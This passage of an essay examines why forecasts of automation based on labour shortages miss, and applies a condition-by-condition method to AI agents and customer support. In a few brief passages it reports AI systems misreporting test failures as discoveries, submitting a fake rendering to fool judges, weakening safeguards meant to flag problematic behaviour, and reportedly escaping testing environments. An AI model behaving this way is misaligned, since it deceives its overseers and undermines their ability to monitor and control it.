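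Their evidence on today's truckers is much less clear, and they call it "very mixed". Compared with similar occupations that computers do not threaten, entry into trucking between 2005–06 and 2015–18 fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among most older men. Among men aged 30 and under, it fell by about as much as in those occupations. That is hard to reconcile with Salman's larger effect among the young, though Salman covers later years, when driverless taxis were on the road. Fear of automation has probably deterred some drivers recently, but it cannot explain why the industry was already projecting a shortage of 111,000 drivers in 2005, when self-driving trucks were not yet a serious prospect.

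Workers' fear that a job will disappear also makes its pay harder to interpret. Rising pay usually means strong demand has made workers scarce, but pay also rises when workers think a job has no future. A forecaster who cites high pay and an aging workforce as reasons to expect automation may be citing the effects of earlier forecasts, and so counting the same opinion twice.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have had a similar effect. In the survey behind *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 27 of 281 medical students, or about 10 percent, said AI would change their choice of specialty, and another 34 percent said it might. Students who had chosen radiology were the most hesitant. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020) surveyed 476 Saudi students in 2019. Radiology was the first choice of 34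 students and the second or third choice of another 91, but it is hard to judge AI's effect from these numbers without a count from before 2016.

Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of which careers people choose. Even if the advice deterred some applicants, American radiology has a fixed number of training places and fills nearly all of them. As long as applicants outnumber places, deterring some of them changes who trains but hardly changes how many do, so the advice cannot have caused much of the American shortage. Trucking has no such cap, so a driver who stays away is more likely to leave a vacancy.

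Forecasts can also prove wrong because they provoke opposition. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, would have had less reason to sue over California's new rules for self-driving trucks if it had expected no effect on jobs. In the model, fear of automation can make the cost date earlier and the permission date later, so whether it speeds or delays adoption depends on which condition is met last.

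### The cases that people remember

Trucking, radiology and translation are famous partly because forecasters got them wrong, so they cannot show how often forecasts based on labor shortages fail. Successful forecasts, such as the prediction that machines would pick tomatoes, get less attention.

Selection also affects which shortages last. When a job is easy to automate, a shortage leads employers to buy machines, and the shortage ends. The jobs still short of workers years later are mostly those that machines could not do. For example, if half of the jobs short of workers are easy to automate, with an 80 percent chance of automation within ten years, and the other half are hard, with a 10 percent chance, the average chance is 45 percent. Of the jobs still done by people and still short of workers ten years later, only about 18 percent are easy ones, so the average chance for the next ten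 years falls to about 23 percent.

The percentages are invented, but the lesson holds whenever jobs differ in how hard they are to automate. A shortage that has lasted for decades, as in Japanese care homes, is evidence that no adequate machine exists. If nothing else has changed, a long shortage should make forecasters expect a longer wait, though they often treat it as a sign that automation must come soon. This no longer applies once a capable new machine appears, because it can suddenly make hard jobs easy to automate.

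A fairer test starts with a full list of occupations and follows them all. A 2013 study by Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne comes close to this for forecasts based on what computers can do. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, and put 47 percent of jobs at high risk. Other researchers got 9 percent when they let tasks vary among people in the same occupation. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, traced much of the gap to the choice of statistical model, because methods that classify each job as either automatable or not count far more jobs as high-risk than methods that allow for degrees.

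Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations held up better than their total of jobs at risk. Cavounidis and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2019, employment in an occupation that Frey and Osborne thought certain to be automated fell by about 18 percent relative to one they thought entirely safe. The result was much the same among occupations that had been growing before 2013, so it was not just a continuation of old declines. Part of the effect may come from workers avoiding the threatened occupations out of dread, since earnings rose faster there.

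The equivalent test of the market-driver argument would be to count how many of the occupations that employers reported as short of workers in, say, 2010 had been automated by 2025.

### Dates for capability and dates for adoption

The best-known forecasts of capability come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers in spring 2016 when machines would be able to do various tasks and jobs. The questions did not involve labor shortages. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, however unlikely that choice was. Levermore (2023) then scored the forecasts for 32 narrow tasks as of February 2023. The table shows some of the dates by which the researchers thought a task had an even chance of being feasible, along with later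 developments.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not done by February 2023, but probably soon afterwards |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless freight since 2025, still dearer than a human driver |
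| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Not done by February 2023 |

The researchers' forecasts implied that about nine milestones should have happened by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. That judgment is partly subjective, with a plausible range from 7 to 15. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. But making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter worsened the score to about 0.27 or 0.29, so the researchers had no strong bias toward optimism or pessimism. Shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31, so they had some idea which tasks would come first.

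Their errors on individual tasks were still large. AI advanced faster than they expected in text and coding and more slowly in robotics. Their date for translation looks about right, but that may be partly luck. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which nine researchers gave a median of ten more years for human-level translation, with answers ranging from one year to 200.

AI researchers gave mathematical research some of the latest dates for automation, and those dates moved a long way between surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. These researchers gave AI even odds of proving theorems fit for top journals by about 2045, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. They gave about 2050 for solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

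The researchers' forecast date for trucking, 2027, is close. Grace and colleagues defined a job as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Aurora's trucks can do much of the driving, but they are not yet cheaper than human drivers. If Goldman Sachs is right that driverless trucks will be cheaper in 2028, the researchers will have missed by about a year. That is a much smaller error than in forecasts that trucks would already have replaced millions of drivers.

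Forecasts of when machines would be capable of a task have thus been closer, on average, than forecasts of when trucking and radiology would adopt them. One reason is that the researchers answered an easier question. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to "Think feasibility, not adoption", which excludes permission, integration and most of the other conditions in the model. The experts surveyed in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) thought machines could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks that people were then paid to do. If they were right, about a fifth of paid tasks could feasibly have been automated but had not been.

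Respondents may not have set adoption aside. In the 2023 survey's forecasts, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. These dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that some respondents thought about adoption when they read about occupations. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level put human-level machines 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a fixed year put them 34 years away.

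Adoption can also outpace forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters came close on most tests of capability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a score of 40 percent and the best model got 40.7. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, but these forecasters erred in the opposite direction from Santens. Customers could start using a chatbot without new equipment or a safety case, so fewer conditions had to be met before a capable model could be sold.

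It is harder to tell whether forecasts based on scarcity did worse than the others, because the three cases contain few pure examples. Mikuckis and colleagues relied on a shortage and probably overestimated AI's contribution by a factor of two or more. The International Transport Forum relied mainly on cost savings, and its scenario of 4.4 million redundant truckers by 2030 is much further off. Morgan Stanley relied on technical progress, and its 2022 date for fully autonomous cars was wrong. Dostert's forecast, which had the largest error, was based on technical capability. Costello and Suarez made the most detailed estimate of the driver shortage but did not use it to predict when driverless trucks would arrive, and their guess about the timing was among the best.

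## The same argument applied to AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents now argue, much as driverless truck developers did in 2015, that their product will soon take over work because employers are short of workers or pay too much for the ones they have. The argument looks stronger for agents because they have improved much faster than driverless trucks did. The target dates of a few of these forecasts have already arrived.

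### Wage bills, skills gaps and a billion agents

The largest figure comes from Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems practice office tasks. When it launched in April 2025, it said it wanted to automate the whole economy and called the market "absurdly large", because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The $60 trillion is an upper limit on what employers could save. Sellers of agents would earn less. If agents did all the work for a tenth of the pay and competition held the price there, sellers would earn $6 trillion a year.

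A large wage bill is evidence for premise 2, that automation would be profitable, but not for premise 3, that a machine is ready. Wages also made up most of national income in 1954, but that did not make Dostert's computer any better at translating Russian. Mechanize set no date. Two of its founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, appeared the same month on an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast called "AGI is still 30 years away", and Erdil did not expect AI to be able to replace remote workers in general until about 2045. They rightly saw no conflict between an enormous market and a long wait.

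In September 2024 Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, announced a goal of a billion agents on its system by the end of 2025. Soon afterwards he described "digital labor" as a market worth trillions of dollars. In December 2025 Salesforce reported about 18,500 deals for the product since its launch, roughly half of them paid. Reaching a billion would have required more than 50,000 agents per deal. The goal was partly salesmanship, but unlike most such claims it had a number and a deadline.

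Gartner, a technology advisory firm, applied this argument to call centers in 2022, before AI agents in the present sense existed. It expected AI to handle one contact in ten in 2026 and cut the cost of call-center workers by $80 billion that year. It said employers would buy the technology because of staff shortages and labor costs. Gartner counted about 17 million call-center workers worldwide, so the saving comes to about $4,700 per worker. If handling a tenth of contacts saves a tenth of labor costs, the average worker would have to cost $47,000 a year, which is plausible in Ohio but not in Manila. Gartner also expected AI to shorten calls that it could not finish, which might explain part of the discrepancy. In a Gartner survey in late 2025, only a fifth of customer service managers said they had cut staff because of AI.

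| Forecast | Reason | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2022: AI saves $80 billion in call-center labor | Staff shortages and labor costs | 2026 | Probably missed |
| Gartner, March 2024: AI will "collapse the skills gap" in cybersecurity | Too few trained staff | 2028 | Open |
| Salesforce, September 2024: a billion agents | Value of the labor agents could do | End of 2025 | Missed |
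| Gartner, March 2025: agents settle 80 percent of common customer service issues | A 30 percent cut in operating costs | 2029 | Open |
| Mechanize, April 2025: the whole economy automated | $60 trillion in wages | None | No date to score |

Gartner predicted that half of entry-level cybersecurity jobs would stop requiring specialized education, so AI would end the shortage by letting more people do the work. Like the truck makers who hoped self-steering would attract recruits, Gartner expected automation to relieve a shortage without replacing anyone. In September 2024 it made a similar forecast for finance, where American accounting firms complain of too few graduates. It expected nine in ten finance departments to use AI by 2026 but fewer than one in ten to cut jobs.

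Other well-known forecasts about agents were not based on the labor market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and gave technical progress as the reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, makes a more careful forecast of this type. METR's researchers timed skilled people on 170 tasks, then estimated the length of task at which each of 12 leading AI models succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated, without using data on the supply of programmers, that if the trend held, by 2030 AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

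### What agents can do at work

OpenAI has better conditions for agents than almost any other employer, because its researchers get the newest models first, know how they fail and do much of their work in code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November how often agents finished these researchers' tasks without human help. The table compares those rates with results from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects.

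| Work | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index projects, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all their work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign. The figures could understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, or overstate it if researchers learn which tasks agents fail and stop assigning them.

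Success rates also differ by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, though an employer would describe both as software work. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

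The Remote Labor Index is a harder test and closer to ordinary commercial work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects from 358 freelancers, including work in architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole job. People then compare its work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

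Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July, about double that of the next model. Part of the jump came from the setup in which the model worked. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the new setup had a second agent play a demanding client, open the files and send the work back for correction until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, against $50 for the other models. American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all 22 that remained.

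Tests of how well AI does remote work have given very different results. On OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, the best model in 2025 matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the tasks. That result came within weeks of the index's 2.5 percent. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval gave the model a well-defined assignment with the relevant files attached, while the index required complete deliverables in dozens of file formats. A forecaster who relied on either number would have misjudged the other by a factor of about twenty.

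Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on jobs its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average when graded against the standard for a human employee. They did well at coding and data analysis but badly on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported the failures as a discovery about the models.

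Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a colleague had submitted it. By November the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, was averaging 82 percent, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two reached contractor level at analyzing a data center.

### The price of trying an agent first

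A client can give a job to an agent and fall back on a person if the result is bad. Let *W* be the person's price, *a* the agent's, *c* the cost of checking the agent's work and *p* the chance that it passes. Trying the agent first costs *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, which is less than *W* when

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / *W*

The projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average. If an agent spends its full $150 limit and checking its work costs nothing, it has to succeed 25 percent of the time to be worth trying. If checking costs $60, a tenth of the average project's price, it has to succeed 35 percent of the time. Fable 5 succeeded 16 percent of the time. But most runs may cost much less than the limit. At $40 a run plus $60 for checking, the threshold would be about 17 percent, so agents may already be close to breaking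 even on work like this.

If freelancers become scarce and their pay rises by 10 percent, along with the pay of whoever checks the work, the threshold falls from 35 percent to just under 33. Agents' scores on the index rose by almost 14 points in about eight months. At that pace, six weeks of technical progress does as much for adoption as the pay rise. The same calculation applies to any equipment that gets cheaper quickly, but no truck fleet has faced such an extreme case.

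Better models do not automatically reduce *c*. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with AI, and 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering that a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Checking such work requires professional software and much of a professional's skill.

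### Use, routine use and displacement

Surveys of businesses mostly measure use of AI. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used it lately. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from just under 4 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. When the bureau broadened the question late in 2025 to cover any business function, the share rose to about 17 percent. A firm in which one person drafts letters with a chatbot could answer yes, so these figures are weak evidence that agents do anybody's job.

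OpenAI is a clear case of *routine use*. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from short exchanges with a chatbot to delegating long tasks, although OpenAI's own staff still used ChatGPT by default for the first months after the company released its coding agent, Codex. By October 2026 the median researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Over a year of 250 working days that would be $600,000, which is no longer small compared with a salary, though OpenAI pays less than list price. The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

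In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Newspapers reported this as a reversal, but Klarna kept using the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people.

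In the summer of 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. At Salesforce, by contrast, Benioff said that September that agents had let the company reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, with some of the others moving to different jobs. Gartner predicted in 2025 that by 2027 half of the organizations planning large cuts in service staff would abandon those plans.

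If agents were displacing many workers in large companies, output per worker should be rising. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that Apollo's chief economist found neither higher profit margins nor higher inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at the 493 large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Flat margins are weak evidence against displacement, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence, though an average across 493 companies could hide big changes in a few departments.

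Freelance markets give the best evidence of *displacement*, as they did in translation, where rates fell long before the number of translators did. A client who no longer needs a freelancer posts no job. In early 2026, managers at Upwork, one of the largest marketplaces, said that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026). The data firm Vollna analyzed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. Some of the general decline may have other causes, but the larger drop was in entry-level jobs, which are the easiest to automate.

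The Remote Labor Index drew its projects from the same marketplace. Agents fail at more than four in five of those projects, which average $600, yet the market for jobs priced just below that is shrinking. The likely explanation is that clients do small jobs themselves with a chatbot and accept worse work than a professional would deliver, because it costs them almost nothing. A test of whether agents equal professionals will therefore miss the beginning of displacement.

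New work has also appeared. Generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork grew 90 percent in a year, but the average contract paid 13 percent less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects. Both results can be true if these projects pay more than other work but less than they did a year earlier. Nearly half of the AI-related IT postings asked for an expert.

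### Software against the occupations short of workers

AI agents spread first in software. If scarcity drove adoption, they would have spread first in the occupations where employers were most short of workers. An analysis Anthropic published in February 2025 found that 37 percent of conversations with its model Claude concerned computing and mathematical work, a field that employs about 3 percent of American workers. Those workers were not especially scarce at the time. The job site Indeed had about a third fewer openings for software developers than before the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1 percent, slightly above the rate for recent graduates in general.

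Employers would have disagreed, since they still listed IT and data skills as the hardest to find in ManpowerGroup's worldwide survey for 2025. This resembles the dispute over truck drivers, in which employers reported a shortage but the usual signs of one were missing. Someone who believed the employers would have ranked software correctly, but for a doubtful reason.

AI agents mostly cannot take over the occupations with better evidence of a shortage. Care workers, nurses and electricians work with their hands. Radiologists are scarce and work at screens, but a doctor must sign the report. A fairer comparison is with other desk jobs, and the cybersecurity industry reports one of the largest shortages. ISC2, the profession's main association, estimated in 2024 that the world was short of 4.8 million security workers. That figure counted the people organizations needed, not the jobs they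 were offering, and respondents to the same study gave lack of budget as the leading cause of understaffing. The government offices that told Congress in the 1960s that they had too few translators were in the same position.

Pay and ease of checking explain software's lead better. American developers earn a median of about $133,000, so *W* is high whether or not developers are scarce. It is obvious when a program doesn't run, and automatic tests catch many other faults, so *c* is low. Developers also keep every past version of their code and can undo a bad change. Work on a building, a patient or a tax return has these advantages to a much smaller degree, if at all.

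The same factors explain differences within software. An agent that monitors a training run is useful even if it raises a few false alarms, because a researcher can check each one. Mistakes in the code that serves a model to millions of people do far more damage and may show up only under heavy traffic. OpenAI has plenty of work in both areas, but agents succeed three times as often at monitoring training runs.

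High pay alone is not enough. Lawyers and finance workers are expensive too, and in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) expect the strongest models to be worth their price in both fields, among others. They argue that many other tasks already do not justify paying for those models. In those tasks, a labor shortage that raised pay could make an agent worth buying, but cheaper models would too, and prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling faster than wages rise.

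### Where agents differ from trucks and switchboards

A firm can start using an AI agent by opening an account, whereas Aurora needed new trucks, a contractor to equip them and insurers for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that works through the screens people already use, filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer work, the model scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. A firm whose agent can use its old software avoids much of the kind of cost AT&T faced when it had to replace telephones and directories before its switches were useful.

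Developers can also improve every agent at once. When a company releases a better model, its customers can switch the same day, whereas Aurora's second-generation equipment reached only a handful of trucks in its first weeks. The drawback is that a single fault can be repeated everywhere, which also worries radiology's insurers. A new version can also fail at things the old one did well, so a careful firm has to test each new version.

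Employers can start agents on work where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting replies that a person reads before sending. A driverless truck can't practice on a highway without risking lives. Agents also accumulate experience faster than trucks. Showing that a harmful mistake happens less often than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without one, by the calculation used for trucks. Klarna's assistant had that many conversations every four days in early 2024.

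Those conversations count as evidence only if somebody would notice a mistake. People notice a truck crash without looking for it, but a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may never complain. The firm then has to read a large sample of the conversations to find the mistakes, so the evidence is no longer cheap to collect.

### Where they meet the old obstacles

Companies are responsible for what their agents do. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars in compensation after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Agents with wider access can do more damage. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In November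 California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, agents had escaped their testing environments. EconoTimes reported both events.

Integration is easier when the software already exists, but much of what an employee knows is not in the software. Epoch gave the models many examples of its house style, and Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer drew a simple one. New employees learn such things from colleagues over months, but somebody has to write them down for an agent to find.

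A person who reads everything an agent produces is a running cost, like the observer PACCAR wanted in the cab of Aurora's trucks. Firms can avoid this cost by checking only a sample if the agent's failures cost little or are easy to spot. If the failures are both costly and hard to spot, firms pay for the agent and most of the worker's wages.

Finally, jobs contain many tasks, and an agent that does most of them well still leaves some for a person. Epoch removed a basic charting assignment from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Nobody at Epoch lost a job over it, and the designers and researchers kept the rest of their work, as the hospital radiologists did.

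### Two views of the pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That window runs from 2026 to 2030, so the forecast is still open. The fall in entry-level postings on Upwork is the sort of early sign we would expect if Amodei is right.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, and think that slower change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a machine can check and on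 open-ended work.

The results from OpenAI and Epoch fit that chasm well. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, since its architecture and animation projects are open-ended and the best score on them still rose sixfold. But the index also gives people who expect rapid change a reason for caution, because the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* calls Fable 5's result a huge leap that still falls short of professional standards on most projects.

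Slow effects now may not mean slow effects later. Windfall Trust describes a theory that automation will arrive later than people expect and then spread faster. Simple arithmetic shows one way this could happen. Suppose a job has ten steps in a row and an agent must get all of them right.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
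| 99% | 90% |

An agent that improves from 80 to 90 percent reliability at each step of a ten-step job still fails at most jobs, so its buyers see little change. Improving to 99 percent raises its success rate from about one job in three to nine in ten. Hong and colleagues at Epoch expect a similar pattern, in which a task passes to the machine only when the output meets the whole standard. Forecasters who extrapolate from the early period of little change would predict automation too late, and those who took a 90 percent benchmark score to mean the job was about to disappear would predict it too early.

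Kapoor and colleagues could answer that even when agents reach 99 percent, companies still have to reorganize, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade customers. This is the limiting-condition model again, with integration as the last condition to be met. The answer is weaker if agents can take over the checking and the reorganizing as well as the work. The evidence so far is mixed. An AI critic helped agents deliver better freelance projects, but AI judges overrated the results by a factor of two or three. OpenAI's staff took only months to move from chatting with AI to delegating work to it, but they build the agents, and few hospitals or insurers could change as quickly.

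## How to forecast when AI agents will be put to work

A shortage of workers seldom determines when automation happens, so forecasters do better to start with the job and consider the labor market near the end.

1. Name one job, one group of employers and one outcome. The outcome can be the first routine use, machines doing half of the work, or a fall in pay or headcount. For telephone operators these were decades apart.
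2. List the job's tasks and estimate how much of the work each one makes up.
3. For the tasks that the outcome depends on, write down what has to be true of cost, reliability, permission and integration. Include the cost of checking the machine's work.
4. Give each condition a probability of being met by the end of each of the next few years, instead of a single date.
5. Find the limiting condition by treating each one in turn as certain and seeing how far the combined probability rises.
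6. Use scarcity only to adjust the cost estimates and to rank which employers will move first.
7. Compare the result with how long similar technologies took, and decide in advance what evidence would change it.

### A worked example: customer-support requests

Customer support suits the method because companies already use agents for it and sellers publish their prices. Routine use has already begun, as Klarna's assistant has answered customers since early 2024. A harder question is when agents will resolve half of the written support requests that a typical large American company receives.

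A forecast of when AI agents will finish customer service requests on their own needs to define "finish". Zendesk, which makes support software, bills for an automated resolution only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI check confirms that the customer got help (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). But customers often come back later than that. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, most of which people handled, and found that 43 percent led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. Many human workers would therefore fail a rule that the customer must never return. A fairer rule is that no employee joins the conversation and customers return no more often than they do after dealing with an employee.

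Suppose 45 percent of requests are questions, such as where an order is, 30 percent are routine account changes, such as replacing a card, and 25 percent are disputes, complaints and exceptions. If AI agents finish 80 percent of the questions, they handle 36 percent of all requests. If they also finish about 47 percent of the routine changes, they handle half of all requests and can leave all the disputes, complaints and exceptions to people.

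The evidence on reliability fits that division. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents deployed by the digital bank Nubank. For four of them, including those for card delivery and credit limits, customer satisfaction scores came within about 1 to 10 points of the scores for expert staff, but the gap was larger for debt management. The Alibaba results are older and less encouraging. In August 2024, fewer than a tenth of its chats were standardized enough for the agent. Handing those to the agent shortened chats and hardly changed how often customers came back, but it substantially lowered their ratings. When employees took over, they rescued chats in which the problem was beyond the agent's ability, but they did worse when the customer was already angry, partly because they put in less effort.

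Cost is less of an obstacle. Zendesk charges $1.50 for each automated resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise. If customer service workers finish six requests an hour, an American employee who costs $25 an hour costs about $4.17 a request, and an offshore worker who costs $8 an hour costs about $1.33. At these assumed rates, an agent is already cheaper than American staff but not offshore staff. Gartner (2026) expects the cost of an AI resolution to pass $3 by 2030, as sellers stop subsidizing their prices and take on harder requests. Even at $3, an agent would still cost less than the American employee.

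Integration looks like the slowest step. Gupta and colleagues advise companies to build secure access to customer data, reliable ways for software to act on accounts and a log of every action before writing instructions for the agent. Nubank also had to turn its staff procedures into ordered steps that an agent could follow. Companies with older systems have fewer engineers and more of this work to do.

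The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the evidence above. Each is the chance that the typical large company has met the condition by the end of the year.

| Condition | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Reliability | 55% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Permission | 80% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Integration | 25% | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| **All four, independent** | 9% | 26% | 45% | 62% |
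| **All four, half linked** | 17% | 35% | 55% | 71% |
| **All four, fully linked** | 25% | 45% | 65% | 80% |

The independent row multiplies the four probabilities together. If the conditions are fully linked, they arrive in step, and the chance equals that of the least likely one. Most real cases fall in between. Let *λ* be the chance that the conditions move together and *p*₁ to *p*₄ their separate probabilities. Then the combined chance is

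*λ* min(*p*₁, …, *p*₄) + (1 − *λ*) *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄

and the half-linked row sets *λ* to 0.5. There are good reasons to expect some linkage here. A better model answers more questions correctly and also helps engineers connect it to old software. A widely reported fraud in which an agent paid out thousands of false refunds would alarm insurers, regulators and managers at the same time.

The forecast reaches a 50% probability in spring 2030 if the conditions are independent, in autumn 2029 if they are half linked, and in spring 2029 if they are fully linked. Full linkage therefore moves the date forward by about a year. A forecast based only on cost would have put the date in the past.

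The limiting condition is the one that raises the forecast most when it is treated as certain to be met. The independent estimate for the end of 2028 is 26 percent. It rises to 29 percent if the cost condition is treated as certain, 30 percent for permission, 34 percent for reliability and 57 percent for integration. Integration is therefore the limiting condition, and the most useful research for improving this forecast would be to find out how many companies let an agent change a customer's account.

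A shortage of support workers has very little effect on the forecast in this example. A 10 percent pay rise increases the cost of a request handled by American staff from $4.17 to $4.58, but the agent was already cheaper. It increases the cost of an offshore request from $1.33 to $1.47, which is still just below Zendesk's lowest price for an automated resolution. At most, scarcity could make the cost condition certain and add three points. It might also draw money toward the other conditions, but a forecaster who can't say how much should leave that out. Scarcity is more useful for ranking companies, since those with American staff in tight local labor markets should move before those with plenty of offshore workers.

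Agents that finish half of customer service requests do not necessarily replace half of the jobs, because faster service can lead customers to make more requests. Tom Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, told Fortune that he had contacted companies' support services about ten times in one week, more than in the whole previous year, because the answers now come at once. If requests rise by 40 percent and agents finish half, employees still handle 70 percent as many as before, and if requests double, they handle just as many. A headcount forecast should therefore include a separate estimate of demand. Gartner (2025) predicted that none of the 500 largest American companies would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. That prediction could prove right even if agents finish most requests.

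### How long earlier technologies took

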